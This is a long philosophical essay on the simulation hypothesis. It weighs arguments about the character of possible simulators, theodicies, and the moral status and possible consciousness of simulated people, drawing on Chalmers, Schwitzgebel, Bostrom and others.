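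With a trillion one-person simulations instead of a million, there are a thousand solitary people for each person on the planet, so the chance of being on the planet falls to about 0.1 per cent. The chances are equal when there are a billion one-person simulations for each planet of a billion people.

Schwitzgebel accepts this way of counting but thinks that the resources needed for large simulations may outweigh it. Chalmers replies that the calculation already includes those resources, because we suppose that there are a million small simulations for each planet on the grounds that small ones need so few. He is right that we shouldn't count the resources twice. But they also affect whether the right figure is a million or a trillion, and it is easy to arrive at large figures.

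Suppose that simulating brains takes most of the computing power, as Bostrom assumes, and that a civilization devotes as much computing power to one-person simulations as to simulated planets. If everyone lives equally long, it simulates equal numbers of solitary people and planet-dwellers. But if the solitary people last ten minutes and the planet-dwellers live for eighty years, the same computing power produces about 4.2 million times as many solitary people. Nearly everyone is then in a brief simulation if we count people, but the two groups are equal if we count moments of experience. Counting moments seems fairer if the question is where you are right now, but Bostrom's principle counts people. Either way, the answer depends on how simulators divide their computing power, which nobody knows.

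The 2022 essay bases its guess about simulators on our own habits. Most simulations that people run are games or scientific studies, and they soon end, so the essay describes our possible creators as "basically gamers". In the later paper, Schwitzgebel adds that when we simulate the whole planet, as in climate models, we represent people only as aggregates. These habits are weak evidence about simulators because, as far as we know, none of our programs contains a conscious being. A player who deletes a city in *SimCity* might hesitate if she thought its citizens were conscious.

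Chalmers and Schwitzgebel disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Chalmers leans towards thinking that if we are simulated, our simulation is large, but he allows at least a one-in-ten chance that it is small. He notes that Schwitzgebel would count this as substantial. Schwitzgebel doesn't think anyone should panic. In a note to *Let's Hope We Don't Live in a Simulation*, he recommends treating the danger like other small risks outside our control and caring slightly more about the short term.

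Simulators who create small simulations needn't be unkind. Chalmers discusses the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that many simulations may contain only one conscious person, surrounded by philosophical zombies, who behave like people but have no experiences. Simulators might prefer this because it takes fewer resources or avoids needless suffering. Chalmers doubts that zombies are possible in practice, though he can't rule them out. If they are possible, a considerate simulator might create only one conscious person to spare billions of others miserable lives, even though no one in the simulation could love that person back.

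### From suffering to character

For the other half of his case, Schwitzgebel supposes that we somehow know our simulation is large and stable, with billions of people and a long past. He needs to suppose this because if our world began last week, nobody died in the Black Death, and most of the world we believe in, including most of its victims, never existed. His two complaints therefore cannot both fully apply.

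He compares a simulator to a god, because she can create our world and perhaps also pause it, copy it, delete it or change its laws. She might have all these powers over us and still be an unimpressive teenager in her own world. He then turns to natural theology, which tries to work out what a god is like by examining the world. Our world contains tooth decay, children dying painfully of cancer, and the Holocaust, so the simulators either cannot prevent such things or prefer not to.

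Schwitzgebel thinks our simulators could probably intervene but choose not to. Giving Hitler a heart attack would have been a minor change that nobody would have found miraculous, and people who can design and build a world can probably manage that much. Perhaps the simulator is a scientist who doesn't care what happens to her subjects, or an artist who thinks her work needs atrocities. If the simulators can't intervene, they made the terrible mistake of launching a world full of conscious people without any way to help them. The lack of easy repairs suggests to him that our creators are cruel or "at best grossly irresponsible".

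This inference moves quickly from what simulators could do to what they care about. The historian could easily give Hitler a heart attack, but she would then be studying a different history. If our world is an ancestor simulation, its suffering may be a copy of suffering in the parent world's past, and a run that left out the Holocaust would not be a simulation of the twentieth century. The suffering would then show that somebody was willing to run that history, but she might have done so for fun, without thinking about it, or after years of debate in a committee. Schwitzgebel would probably answer that willingness is bad enough, since he asks what kind of ethics board would approve the experiment. His question is whether research could justify so much suffering, and we can't infer the simulators' answer from the suffering alone.

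We also can't see what simulators may have prevented. If they had given Hitler a heart attack before he took power, it would have looked natural. They may have done this to people who would have done even more harm, and we would know those people, if at all, as minor politicians who died of heart attacks. This doesn't excuse the disasters that did happen, but it means we can't tell whether simulators never intervene or sometimes do.

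### Whether it is worse to have someone to blame

Schwitzgebel thinks we should hope that careless or cruel simulators don't exist, even though the world contains the same amount of pain either way. He argues that it is worse for a child to die by murder or neglect than in an accident that nobody could foresee. If he is right that our makers would owe us benevolence, then every death they could easily have prevented is more like neglect than like an accident. If we live on a "large, stable rock" instead, no maker had a duty to prevent those deaths.

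Chalmers replies that this complaint applies to creators in general, so Schwitzgebel should conclude that we ought to hope nobody created us. He suspects that any creator of our world is morally imperfect at best. But we already know how much suffering there is, and he isn't sure that learning about an imperfect creator would make things much worse. Perhaps the world would be ethically worse without being worse for us. We would have more reason to fear a sudden end, but also to hope for an afterlife.

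These positions are compatible. If two patients died of the same infection, one of them because the surgeon didn't wash his hands, many people would say that something worse happened in that case, although the illnesses were identical. They would mean that the patient was wronged as well as harmed. That supports Schwitzgebel's judgement about the world, but it doesn't show that the patient suffered more. The surgeon's conduct also matters to people still waiting for operations, because he will probably do it again. For people inside a running simulation, the simulators' character matters mostly because it is evidence of what the simulators will do next.

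Chalmers also makes a positive case for simulated life. He holds that objects in a simulation are real, although they are made of digital processes, so a simulated person can have real friendships, achievements and decisions. In his reply to Helton, he is tempted by the thesis that a simulated life is "roughly as good" as an unsimulated one if the two worlds are built alike and every mind in one has a counterpart in the other. He says "roughly" because an unsimulated world might gain some value from being natural or fundamental.

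The thesis compares simulated and unsimulated worlds that otherwise match. Simulated people may live in bad kinds of world more often, so the thesis does not imply that our lives are probably as good if we are simulated as they would be if we were not. Chalmers agrees that a world where nobody else is conscious would be very bad for most people. He thinks this is more because the other minds would be missing than because we would lack knowledge of them. Someone whose friends are conscious, but who believes it for poor reasons, is only a little worse off than someone who knows it.

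Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a life among other conscious people is worth 100 and a life among zombies is worth 20, whether simulated or not. If one simulated person in ten lives among zombies and no unsimulated person does, the average simulated life is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20, or 92. Each simulated life is still as good as its unsimulated counterpart. But a person who doesn't know which kind of simulation she might be in would have some reason to prefer not being simulated, and Chalmers accepts that each of us perhaps has such a reason.

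### Defending the makers

Theologians have long offered theodicies, which are explanations of why a good god would permit evil. Leibniz held that God chose the best of all possible worlds. If simulators did the same, ours would be the best world their technology could produce, and Hitler's early death would somehow have led to something worse. The philosopher Eleonore Stump has suggested that God gives each person only the suffering that offers them their best chance to flourish.

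Schwitzgebel does not think these defences are strictly impossible. But if they were right, he points out, curing a three-year-old of Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited illness, would make the world worse, and starving to death would be some children's best chance of getting what they most deeply want. Like Hume, he thinks someone already certain of a good and all-powerful God might reasonably accept these conclusions, but someone who looked at the world without that certainty would hardly arrive at them.

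Chalmers thinks the traditional defences are about as convincing for simulators as they are for God. His example is that our world may contain enough good to outweigh the evil, so that creating it, perhaps alongside other good worlds, is better than not creating it. This defence seems less convincing for simulators in one respect. An all-powerful god could create every world worth having, so ours need not take the place of a better one, but a simulator with a finite computer has to choose, and running our world may mean not running a happier one. Leibniz's defence, however, suits simulators better than it suits God, because engineers have technical limits.

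Some religious philosophers have used simulators to defend God. Dainton (2018), in *Natural evil*, distinguishes moral evils, such as murder, from natural evils, such as earthquakes and childhood cancers. A believer can say that God permits moral evils because he gave people free will, but it is harder to explain why he would make a world with so much disease. Dainton suggests that God made the ground level of reality, where there is much less natural evil, and that people there, or in a world between theirs and ours, freely chose to build our simulation with settings that produce earthquakes and cancer. They wanted or allowed this suffering, just as the designers of *Grand Theft Auto* wanted or allowed its violence. On this view, the natural evils in our world are really moral evils, and God permits them because he gave the simulators free will.

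*The Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups this proposal with older attempts to explain natural evil as moral evil, which blamed fallen angels or the sins of the first humans. Dainton thinks his version is better because it doesn't conflict with science. Earthquakes still come from the movement of the Earth's crust, with no need for demons to cause it. His explanation also doesn't require computers to be conscious, since it would also work for people with biological brains wired into a virtual world or living on an artificially built planet.

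Dainton assumes that God is perfectly good and that our simulators are neither all-powerful, all-knowing nor maximally good. They might create worlds for research, for amusement or as works of art. He wonders whether ours is an experiment to find out how a world like this one could contain less natural evil. One objection is that a good God would not permit technology capable of creating virtual hells. Dainton replies that the laws of our world already permit technologies of mass suffering, and that most simulated people may have good lives. His simulators may therefore be only moderately bad. He reaches this view by first ruling out God as the culprit, so it does not independently support Schwitzgebel's suspicions.

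### Good simulators and bad worlds

Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, makes the opposite assumption about simulators. He supposes that a civilization with very advanced technology is also likely to be morally advanced, and would think it a basic duty to respect any being with interests of its own, whatever that being is made of. He calls this the posthuman morality hypothesis. He sets aside cruel, careless and deranged simulators, partly because he finds them a "sterile and hopeless" way to make sense of suffering, and asks what kind of simulation morally advanced simulators could have made that would look like our world.

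Gualeni first supposes that the simulators lack full control over the simulation. They may be unable to predict what will happen or correct it, and they may think that switching it off would be a kind of genocide. They could then be blameless if ours is their first simulation, or the first in which anyone with moral status evolved, but they would not be allowed to run another after seeing the results. Alternatively, they may have known the risks and judged that the knowledge they gained would do enough good to outweigh the suffering. Gualeni compares this to the usual defence of medical research on animals. He finds some consolation in both possibilities, because our suffering would at least be useful to somebody.

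The excuse that ours is the simulators' first simulation weakens the reason for thinking we are simulated at all. Bostrom's argument depends on interested civilizations running a great many simulations. If each runs only one, about the size of a single unsimulated history, then Nᵢ in his formula is 1, and fₛᵢₘ cannot be more than one half, even if every civilization becomes posthuman and wants to run a simulation. If one in ten becomes posthuman and one in a hundred of those is interested, the fraction is 0.001/1.001, or about 0.1 per cent. The more simulators we excuse in this way, the less likely we are to be in a simulation. The defence that simulations provide useful knowledge doesn't have this problem, since simulators might want knowledge from many runs, but it depends on whether that knowledge could justify the suffering.

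Gualeni next supposes that the simulators have complete control. They could then go back and edit out any suffering once they had what they wanted, and for us it would never have happened. Since we do suffer, he concludes that good simulators with complete control must have forgotten about us, perhaps because someone turned off the monitoring software by mistake. Forgetting a populated world is hard to reconcile with his initial assumption that the simulators are a morally advanced civilization.

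The argument from editing also seems mistaken. Gualeni points out that editing a simulation generated all at once would only create a different simulation and leave our experiences unchanged. The same seems true of a simulation that runs through time. If simulators run a famine and then rerun those years with better harvests, the people in the first run still starved, and they would have seen just what we see. Our suffering therefore doesn't show that simulators will never go back and run a kinder version.

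### What one world can show

Dainton and Gualeni both consider the world's disease and disaster, but their conclusions about simulators mostly reflect what they assumed beforehand. Such assumptions can even affect whether evil counts as evidence for or against our being simulated. Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that believers who are certain God exists must conclude from natural evil that our universe is most likely a computer simulation, which he expects them to find very unpalatable. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that evil makes it less likely that we are simulated. People have gradually extended moral concern to more kinds of beings, and he expects simulators to have continued the trend until it included simulated people. Such simulators would probably not have made a world like ours.

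Some invented numbers show how the same evidence can point both ways. A believer starts with a 1 per cent credence that we are simulated. She thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that a good God would put this much natural evil at the ground level, and one chance in two that a simulated world would contain it. Her credence should rise to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83 per cent.

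An unbeliever starts at 25 per cent. He is sure that unguided nature would produce suffering like ours, and thinks there is one chance in five that simulators would allow it. His credence should fall to

(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1) ≈ 6 per cent.

If he thought simulators were certain to allow suffering, his credence would stay at 25 per cent. The existence of suffering should change each person's credence only as much as their prior opinions about gods and simulators warrant.

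We may not be able to tell from our world whether its simulators care about us. A simulator who doesn't care might produce a world like ours, but so might one who cares and either can't intervene or believes that her study is too important to spoil. If both kinds would produce such a world equally often, observing ours doesn't change the odds between them. Schwitzgebel would say that the caring simulator is less common, because people who can build a world can usually adjust it. That is a reasonable guess about technology, but it gives little reason to think that few researchers would choose not to intervene.

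Our world is strong evidence against a simulator who sees everything, can change anything and puts our welfare first. It is also evidence against a dedicated sadist, who could have made it much worse. Dainton takes his example of a virtual hell from Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, in which machines torment billions of conscious people for vast stretches of time. Our world contains terrible suffering, including genocide, but it also contains pleasure and anaesthetics. Many possible simulators, including the historian, fall between these extremes, and we cannot tell them apart by observing our world.

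Once her study was over, a simulator who never cared about us would delete our world when she needed the computer, while one who had hated leaving us to suffer might keep it running at her own expense. Neither would have relieved our famines, so the famines don't show which kind we have. The famines are much better evidence that simulators would let us come to harm than that they would switch us off.

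## What would give a simulated being moral status

In *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that creates simulated humans with complete simulated brains and tortures them to learn how people react to torture. He suggests that we would naturally ask about the simulated humans' mental lives. The project is horrific if they are conscious and suffer, but perhaps acceptable if they have no experiences. Cosmologists already simulate the history of stars and galaxies, and nobody expects them to get ethics approval.

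The project might also be wrong because it could make the staff crueller or give the agency ideas for interrogating people in its own world. But these objections would apply equally if the staff practised on lifelike dolls, so they don't show that anyone wrongs the simulated prisoners. Whether anyone does depends on whether the prisoners have moral status. A human prisoner is conscious, feels pain, wants the pain to stop and can reason about how to stop it. Because she has all these features, her case can't show which of them gives her moral status, so philosophers imagine beings that have some of them and lack others.

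### Zombies and Vulcans

Consciousness, in the broad sense, means having experiences of any kind, such as seeing a grey wall or thinking about a meeting. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham held in the eighteenth century that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) inspired the modern animal-rights movement, calls sentience "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others". Chalmers draws the boundary more widely, because he thinks any capacity for consciousness gives a being at least some moral status, and that a being without it has none.

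Chalmers's zombie trolley problem tests whether consciousness matters morally. A runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless you switch it to another track, where it will kill five philosophical zombies. The only relevant difference is that the zombies have no experiences. Most people in the audiences he has polled have said you should switch tracks and kill the zombies.

This supports the claim that conscious beings matter more than zombies, but it leaves open whether zombies matter at all. If each zombie counted for a tenth as much as a human, five would count for half a human, and you should still switch. Chalmers therefore tries a harder case, with one conscious chicken on one track and a planet of humanlike zombies on the other. Some people would still kill the zombies, but others would kill the chicken, presumably because they think intelligent behaviour gives the zombies some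 moral status. Chalmers admits his own intuition wavers.

Assume that a chicken counts for a thousandth as much as a human and that the planet has eight billion zombies. Saving the chicken instead of the zombies is then right only if each zombie counts for less than one eight-trillionth of a human. Someone who hesitates may be unsure that zombies count for nothing. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), an interview about the book, Chalmers says he is not convinced that consciousness is the only thing that matters morally. Intelligence, planning or reasoning might also matter in themselves, though he would still kill an unconscious being rather than its conscious equivalent.

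He also has an argument that doesn't rely on trolleys. A being that can never be conscious has no point of view from which things could go well or badly, and he takes this as a reason to deny it moral status. People who base moral status on desires will not accept this. They may say that if a zombie has spent ten years building a boat, sinking the boat is bad for the zombie because it defeats the zombie's aim, even though the zombie feels no disappointment. But they then have to say which aims matter, because a thermostat set to 20 degrees also has an aim of sorts, and few people think we wrong it by opening a window.

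Chalmers tests whether moral status requires feelings by imagining a more extreme version of Mr Spock, the unemotional Vulcan in *Star Trek*. A "philosophical Vulcan" is conscious but not sentient, in that it feels no pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. It may still want to advance science, help others or raise a family. If Bentham and Singer are right, a Vulcan has no moral status. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work, and obviously wrong to kill a planet of them to save one human.

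He recognises that this Vulcan wants to go on living, so its desires might explain why killing it is wrong. He therefore imagines another that does not care whether it lives or dies, and he still thinks killing it would be monstrous. But a Vulcan that doesn't mind dying may still want to finish a proof, and killing it would frustrate that desire. A being with no desires at all might only gaze at a patch of blue, and it is much harder to say what it would lose by dying. Singer's supporters can also reply that nobody can really picture a scientist who gets no satisfaction from a result, so when we object to killing the Vulcan, we are protecting an imagined person with faint feelings.

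A tradition going back to Kant bases moral status on rational agency, the ability to set goals and act for reasons. If this were the only ground, babies and dogs would have no moral status, so it is more plausible as one ground among several. Relationships may also count. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) cites the philosopher Mary Ann Warren, who thinks that relationships with people give pets and babies a higher moral status than their capacities alone would. Oddly, this could mean that simulators who grew fond of simulated people would owe them more than simulators who never observed them.

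### When the grounds disagree

Suppose the historian studying 1914 wants to simulate the German mobilisation accurately but would rather nobody suffered. She gives the general staff a simulated railway planner, who works out timetables, revises them when a bridge is down and wants the trains to arrive on time. Nothing ever feels good or bad to him. If he thinks about his timetables consciously, he has moral status by Chalmers's standard but not by Singer's. Someone who bases moral status on desires or agency would also grant it to him, even if he did all his planning without any experience.

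| | Consciousness of any kind | Sentience | Desires or agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner who thinks consciously but feels nothing good or bad | Has moral status | Has none | Has moral status |
| Planner with no experiences | Has none | Has none | Has moral status |
| Simulated mouse that feels pain | Has moral status | Has moral status | Perhaps, if it has desires |

Nobody could torture the planner in the ordinary sense, because nothing hurts him. By Singer's standard, the historian could also delete him halfway through a timetable without wronging him. But if desires or agency are enough for moral status, deleting him might wrong him by preventing him from finishing his work.

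Simulators who accept Singer's standard might try to avoid wronging anyone by building only people like the planner, but this would often spoil the research. They couldn't study a panic with a general staff that cannot panic, and the intelligence agency wants to know what people do when they are in pain.

A simulated person with all the experiences of a human being can suffer, has desires and can reason, so she has moral status whichever of these is the correct ground for it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Chalmers concludes that it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. This depends on his view that a simulated brain would be conscious in much the same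 way as ours.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that a computer could have human experiences imagines turning a brain into a computer in small steps. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, assumes that a computer could calculate how each part of the brain responds to its inputs. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A tiny machine replaces one neuron and responds to every signal just as the neuron did. The neurons around it receive the same signals as before, so the patient behaves as before.
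2. Other machines replace the remaining neurons one at a time. The patient acts normally throughout and says at every stage that she is conscious.
3. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.
4. If it vanished suddenly, a single replacement ended a rich conscious life. We can divide that replacement into ten smaller ones and ask again, until the whole difference depends on one neuron or less. This seems extremely unlikely.
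5. If it faded, there was a stage at which she might have seen only in black and white while praising the colours of a sunset. She would have believed that nothing had changed. This also seems unlikely, because she would be badly out of touch with her own experience while functioning normally.
6. The most plausible conclusion is that her consciousness stayed, so the fully artificial brain is conscious.

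The machines could send their signals to a computer by radio, so that by the end the computer did all the processing. If the computer then gave her a virtual body and city, she would be a simulated person.

Chalmers grants that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but he says the same is true of a system of neurons. He knows of no principled difference between them that would let only one be conscious.

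The case against fading is most open to doubt because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some people blinded by damage to the visual parts of the brain insist that they can see. But their mistake comes with a fault in how the brain works, and it affects their behavior, as when they walk into furniture. The patient in the thought experiment has no such fault. A critic must therefore claim that someone can lose most of her experience with no change in anything she thinks, remembers or does. This is possible, but we would need a strong reason to believe it.

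### Why a simulated storm is not wet

A simulated brain may only represent pain without producing any, just as a simulated hurricane produces no wind. This argument owes much to the philosopher John Searle, who argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough by itself to produce a mind. He thought a machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain.

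Searle imagines himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that a computer following a program would not understand anything either.

A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it. He answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. But something can be true of a part of a person without being true of the person. A man's heart may weigh 300 grams, for example, though the man does not. Searle's example shows that whoever carries out a program need not understand what the program understands, just as a single neuron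 need not feel a headache, but it doesn't show that the program understands nothing.

Chalmers points out that simulations preserve some properties and not others. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because anything with the right organisation is one. The storm comparison therefore doesn't settle whether simulated pain would be real. Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that consciousness also depends on organisation, in which case a simulation with the right organisation would feel pain. If that argument fails, pain may be lost in simulation, as wetness is.

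Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to say exactly what a simulation would have to preserve. They distinguish four relations between a machine and a brain:

- In external simulation, an observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the brain's states.
- In implementation, the machine's states also change as the computation requires, across the whole range of possible inputs.
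- In intrinsic realisation, those states are also real divisions in the machine, which affect how it responds when something disturbs it, rather than groupings that an observer chose.
- In duplication, the machine also has the relevant physical constitution of the brain.

Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, then intrinsically realising that organisation is enough for consciousness, and duplication is unnecessary. On this view, anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must name the relevant structure it lacks. They do not claim that every simulation is conscious, or that they have refuted the view that consciousness depends on chemistry.

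In the torture case, suppose the agency records every state of a simulated prisoner's brain during a session and replays the recording a thousand times. The replay goes through the same states in the same order, but would do so even if the interrogator stopped. On Kanai and Ma's account of implementation, it does not implement the prisoner's mind and so gives no reason to think that she suffers a thousand more times.

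*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) describes a different difficulty, raised by the philosopher Ned Block. Suppose a hundred billion people each act as one neuron and exchange radio signals, so that together they copy the organisation of a brain. Block thinks it implausible that this crowd would have experiences of its own, beyond those of its members. Most people probably share his reaction. But if we did not already know that brains are conscious, billions of cells passing chemicals to one another would not seem likely to produce experience either, so our intuitions may be a poor guide to whether unfamiliar systems are conscious.

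### The physical activity of brains

In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) objects to the first step of the replacement argument. He doubts that it makes sense to speak of a perfect artificial copy of a neuron, because the timing of a neuron's signals matters to what the brain does, and any substitute made from different material will differ slightly in timing. The patient's behaviour will change too, at first by a millisecond or by a millimetre in a hand movement. As more neurons are replaced, the changes could grow, and her experience could change or fade with them.

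Godfrey-Smith thinks the physical details may matter a great deal. Following the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, he describes two kinds of electrical activity in brains: brief spikes that neurons send one another, and slower oscillations across large areas as ions move through cell membranes. The oscillations make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes affect the oscillations. Which group of active neurons a neuron joins may depend on exactly when it fires. A computer can calculate what the oscillations would do by writing numbers into its memory, but he thinks this would only represent them. A conscious machine might have to contain something that actually oscillates in the right way.

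Chalmers replied that the simulation hypothesis requires only humanlike people, not perfect copies. Godfrey-Smith answered that he was criticising the argument for conscious simulations, which does rely on perfect copies. He is right, but a weaker version of the argument may survive. A mild fever changes the timing of signals in the brain, yet the person remains conscious. If a patient's neurons were replaced with artificial ones, and each neuron and the whole brain stayed within the range of ordinary variation, it would still be strange for her experience to disappear without her noticing.

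The oscillations are harder to replace gradually. While some of the patient's neurons are still alive, the machines around them must move real ions to keep the oscillations going, or those neurons will fire at the wrong times. A computer can replace the moving ions with numbers only when the last neuron has gone. That is one large physical change at the end, and the earlier steps give us little evidence about whether consciousness would survive it. Someone who believes that consciousness depends only on organisation will think this change makes no difference, but the replacement argument was supposed to give us a reason for that belief.

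### Integrated information and ordinary computers

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, gives a more specific reason for doubt. It identifies consciousness with Φ (phi), a measure of how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) explains why feedback matters to the theory. When parts of a system affect one another in loops, what the system does next depends on the state of the whole. A system whose signals only travel forwards can produce the same behaviour, but its Φ is zero, so under the theory it is not conscious.

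Brains are full of loops, whereas each transistor in an ordinary computer depends on only a few others, whatever program is running. In *Consciousness* (2015), Tononi and his fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch conclude that even a simulation of every neuron and synapse would not be conscious, just as a simulation of a giant star does not bend space and time around the computer.

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that, by the same theory, a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very like a natural brain's. A simulator's moral obligations would then depend on her hardware. The agency could run the same torture program on two machines and get identical screams from both, but only one might contain a victim.

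In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers says he is very dubious that running a simulated brain on a central processor would prevent it from being conscious. Billions of simulated neurons would still be interacting, and he doesn't see why it should matter that a processor carries their signals. Even if it did matter, people could run the simulation on parallel hardware. Conscious simulations would then still be possible, but simulators would have to find out which of their machines could contain a person.

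Shanahan asks what a supporter of the theory would do if his own comfort were at stake. Suppose someone secretly switches Tononi's brain over to a digital simulation, tortures him, then restores his biological neurons with the memories intact. According to the theory, nobody felt any pain, but Tononi would surely complain. Suppose he is then offered $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memories erased before he is switched back. If he believes the theory, he should accept, because he would feel no pain, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

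Someone who was 95 per cent sure of the theory could sensibly refuse, because they would be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of torture in return for $10,000. Refusing would therefore not show that the theory is false. The example shows how confident we would need to be before treating simulated torture as harmless.

Shanahan also objects to integrated information theory itself. Tononi and his digital twin would both insist that they were conscious, through equivalent chains of cause and effect. Φ plays no part in either chain, so it is hard to see why only Tononi is entitled to his certainty. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory for a related reason. They think an account of consciousness should help explain why we talk about it, but the theory allows a system to be highly conscious or barely conscious whatever its psychology.

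### Brain simulations and convincing imitations

These replacement arguments all concern simulations that preserve the working parts of a human brain. They start with a conscious person, and the question is whether a series of small changes could remove her consciousness. But a programmer could also produce humanlike behaviour without copying a brain, as with Bostrom's shadow-people. A shadow-person is not made by gradually changing a conscious person, so the arguments give no reason to think it is conscious.

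An extreme imitation would be a lookup table, which stores a response to every possible history of inputs. To cover even a conversation of twenty sentences, each chosen from a thousand, the table would need 10^60 entries, more than there are atoms in the Earth. Nobody will build such a table, but it shows that two systems can behave alike and have almost nothing in common inside. Kanai and Ma had earlier defined a system's functional states by how it would respond to all possible future inputs. They now think this definition is incomplete as an account of consciousness, because a lookup table that gave the same responses as a brain would count as equivalent to it.

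The agency's prisoner might scream because a simulated brain is in pain, because a short script plays a scream whenever the interrogator presses a key, or because a contented simulated actor is playing the part. Bostrom and Shulman think it could be permissible for well-off digital actors to play characters in pain, as human actors do, and that systems that mimic suffering without consciousness could also be acceptable substitutes. They would not allow an actor to play the part by creating, inside its own mind, another mind that really suffers.

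Some imitations may be conscious anyway. Chalmers is inclined to think that any system with human-level behaviour is probably conscious, and Bostrom and Shulman expect that some artificial minds very unlike brains could be too. This is a different argument, about what it takes to produce such behaviour, and it is only as strong as our theories of consciousness.

Present AI systems do not simulate whole human brains, so the replacement argument does not apply to them. Elamrani concludes that current attempts at artificial consciousness are most likely not conscious in the human sense, although some metaphysical views allow that they may have a form of subjective experience. Kanai and Ma do not claim that today's digital systems have the organisation they describe.

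A simulator who wanted to avoid harming anyone could use imitations of people wherever these were good enough. The historian can probably script the crowd at the roadside in Sarajevo. The ministers whose decisions she is studying would be harder to script, because she doesn't yet know what they would do. If she needs to simulate their brains to find out, the people most important to her research also have the strongest claim to be conscious.

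### Deciding without knowing

Simulators may have to act before anyone settles these questions. They could take a precautionary approach and treat a being as conscious whenever there is a realistic chance that it is. Or they could give it an expected weight, the chance that it is conscious multiplied by how much it would matter if it were.

In one version of the trolley problem, five full brain simulations are on one track and one ordinary human is on the other. If each simulated person matters as much as the human when conscious, and not at all otherwise, the choice depends on how likely the simulations are to be conscious. Godfrey-Smith allows a 10 per cent chance that humanlike simulations are conscious, which gives the five an expected weight of 5 × 0.1, or half a human, so we should save the human. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers gives a probability of at least 50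 per cent, which raises their expected weight to at least 2.5 humans, so we should save the simulations. The answer changes at 20 per cent, and nobody knows how to show whether the true probability is above or below that.

This problem gets worse as the number of simulations grows. If there were a billion simulations on the track, anyone who gave them more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being conscious would have to let the human die. We could ignore very small probabilities, but any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

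The calculation also leaves out how the risk is distributed. Gamblers can rely on expected values because their wins and losses tend to even out over many bets. They would not even out here, because if one of these simulations is conscious, the others presumably are too. Suppose a parent world accepts the 10 per cent figure and makes the same choice a thousand times. It has a 90 per cent chance of saving a thousand people without killing anyone, and a 10 per cent chance of killing five thousand people to save a thousand.

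Precaution avoids that disaster, but it could mean letting a thousand certainly conscious people die to protect programs that probably feel nothing. It is more attractive when protection requires little sacrifice. The agency can spare its simulated prisoners without letting anyone die, and would lose only some information. Even if each prisoner has only a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, torturing a thousand of them has the same expected weight as torturing a hundred human beings.

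That figure assumes that the prisoners matter only if they are conscious. A director who thinks desires or rational agency might also be enough should give them more weight. If she is sure that they feel nothing, she has no grounds for calling it torture, but she may still have to ask whether she wrongs them by thwarting their plans.

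## What changes if we imagine that we are the simulated ones

Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to switch a runaway trolley onto five conscious simulated people to save one ordinary human. In chapter 18 of *Reality+*, he admits that it may seem unreasonable to let a human being die for the sake of "a few computer processes". He responds by imagining that we live in a simulation ourselves. He thinks our simulators would be wrong to kill five of us to save one person in "the next universe up", even if they had the power to do it, and that the same goes for what we do to conscious people in our own simulations.

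If we are simulated, our own parents and children are processes on somebody's servers, and describing them that way does not make their deaths matter less. Yet someone who pictures the trolley hitting a rack of servers may feel nothing for the five people running on it.

### The argument in full

Chalmers gives the argument in a few sentences. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. If we were simulated, it would be wrong for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of themselves.
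2. The simulated people we might create would resemble us in every morally relevant respect.
3. We would resemble our simulators in every morally relevant respect.
4. If two acts are alike in every morally relevant respect, either both are wrong or neither is.
5. Therefore, it would be wrong for us to kill five simulated people to save one of ourselves.

Chalmers does not state premise 2 when he imagines that we are simulated, but the argument fails without it. If our simulated people were much less like persons than we are, we could infer little about how to treat them from a wrong done to us.

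Premise 4 is hard to deny. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, use a similar principle to argue that some possible AIs would deserve as much moral consideration as humans. Under their "Difference Test", anyone who gives one kind of being more consideration than another should be able to name a relevant difference between them. Someone who can't may be suspected of bias. They leave open whether the relevant differences concern reasoning, pain, social relationships or some mixture of these, so people with different theories of moral status can use the test.

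Premise 3 could fail if our simulators are far more capable than we are. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the term "super-patient" for a being with a higher moral status than humans. Some philosophers think no being could have a higher status than ours, while others, such as Shelly Kagan, think one could, because the capacities that give us our status could exist to a superhuman degree. If one posthuman counted for more than five of us, our simulators might be justified in killing five of us to save her. But that would not justify us in killing five simulated humans to save one ordinary human. The simplest solution is to suppose that the person in the parent world is also an ordinary human.

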